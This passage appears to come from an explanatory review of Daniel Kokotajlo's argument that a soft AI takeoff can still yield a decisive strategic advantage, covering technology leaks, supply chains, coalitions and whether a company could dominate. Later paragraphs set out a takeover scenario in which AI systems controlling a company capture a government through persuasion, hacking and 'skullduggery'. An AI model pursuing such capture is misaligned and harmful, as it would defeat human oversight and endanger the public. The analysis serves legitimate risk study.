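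Leaks can erode a technological lead. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought an AI company could guard its secrets better, because one project leaks much less than an entire economy. If secrets lasted about a year, as in Mansfield's data, a leader could reach the four-month threshold but not the three-year one.

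Nobody has tested whether the lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that he would like to see data on this. He was also puzzled that his corrected model makes dominance hard while history seems full of sudden upsets in the balance of power.

### Supply chains and coalitions

The original post described Germany's 1939 army being transported to 1910. One reader objected that its tanks would win every battle they reached but would run out of fuel, because the industry of 1910 could not supply enough fuel or steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo answered that the army could take western Europe first and reorganise its industry within a year or two, then conceded that the reader might be right. The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had roughly a thirty-year advantage in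 weapons and still failed politically.

The supply problem is more serious for AI than for the historical cases. A developer that gained thirty years' worth of ideas in four months would have had only those four months to build anything, whereas a navy thirty years ahead would have had all that time to build its ships. Chip factories alone take years to build. The argument is strongest where software is enough by itself, as in breaking into computer systems, and weakest where the leader needs factories or armies.

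Rivals can also combine, as countries could have done during the Industrial Revolution if one state had hoarded its technology. They could have shared their own technology with each other and denied it to that state. Kokotajlo replied that AI research would be harder to pool than trade, because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That was plausible in 2019, but AI agents weaken the argument, since two companies could share models and experiment records without their staff meeting. He also replied that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could gain a decisive advantage, though he admitted that calling the whole world economy one project would be a stretch.

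Two rivals may also be able to destroy each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union could with nuclear weapons. In that case, a lead in ideas might not give either one a decisive advantage.

### A company or a country

Christiano accepted part of Kokotajlo's case. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as saying that a major world power might pull ahead and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He did not think the same of a smaller entity such as a company.

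A commenter on the review suggested that an AI system controlling more than half of the world's economic output could probably take over by brute force, which gives a rough upper limit on the share needed for dominance. Anthropic's yearly revenue of over $65 billion in August 2026 was less than a tenth of one per cent of world output. A company also depends on a government for permits and the protection of its property, and a government that felt threatened could seize the company.

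Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government rather than fighting it. The company would use lobbying and activism backed by better technology, and perhaps "some skullduggery". He usually assumed that AI systems the company had built or bought would already have taken control of the company. On this view, the company needs only enough of a lead in persuasion, planning or hacking to capture a state, which would then supply the army and the factories.

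This answers the objection about size but introduces a new uncertainty, because the naval and colonial examples involve states defeating other states. They are weak evidence of how large a technological lead a company would need to capture its own government. Officials would also have time to notice if the attempt took years.

Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the relevant research would probably get far enough ahead. He gave no calculation, but his earlier model allows one. If the company keeps all its findings, everyone else shares theirs and nothing leaks, its lead grows by about five months a year. If progress were a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, the company would need a four-month lead, which it could build from nothing in a little over eight months. At ten times faster, it would need a three-year lead, which would take seven years to build.
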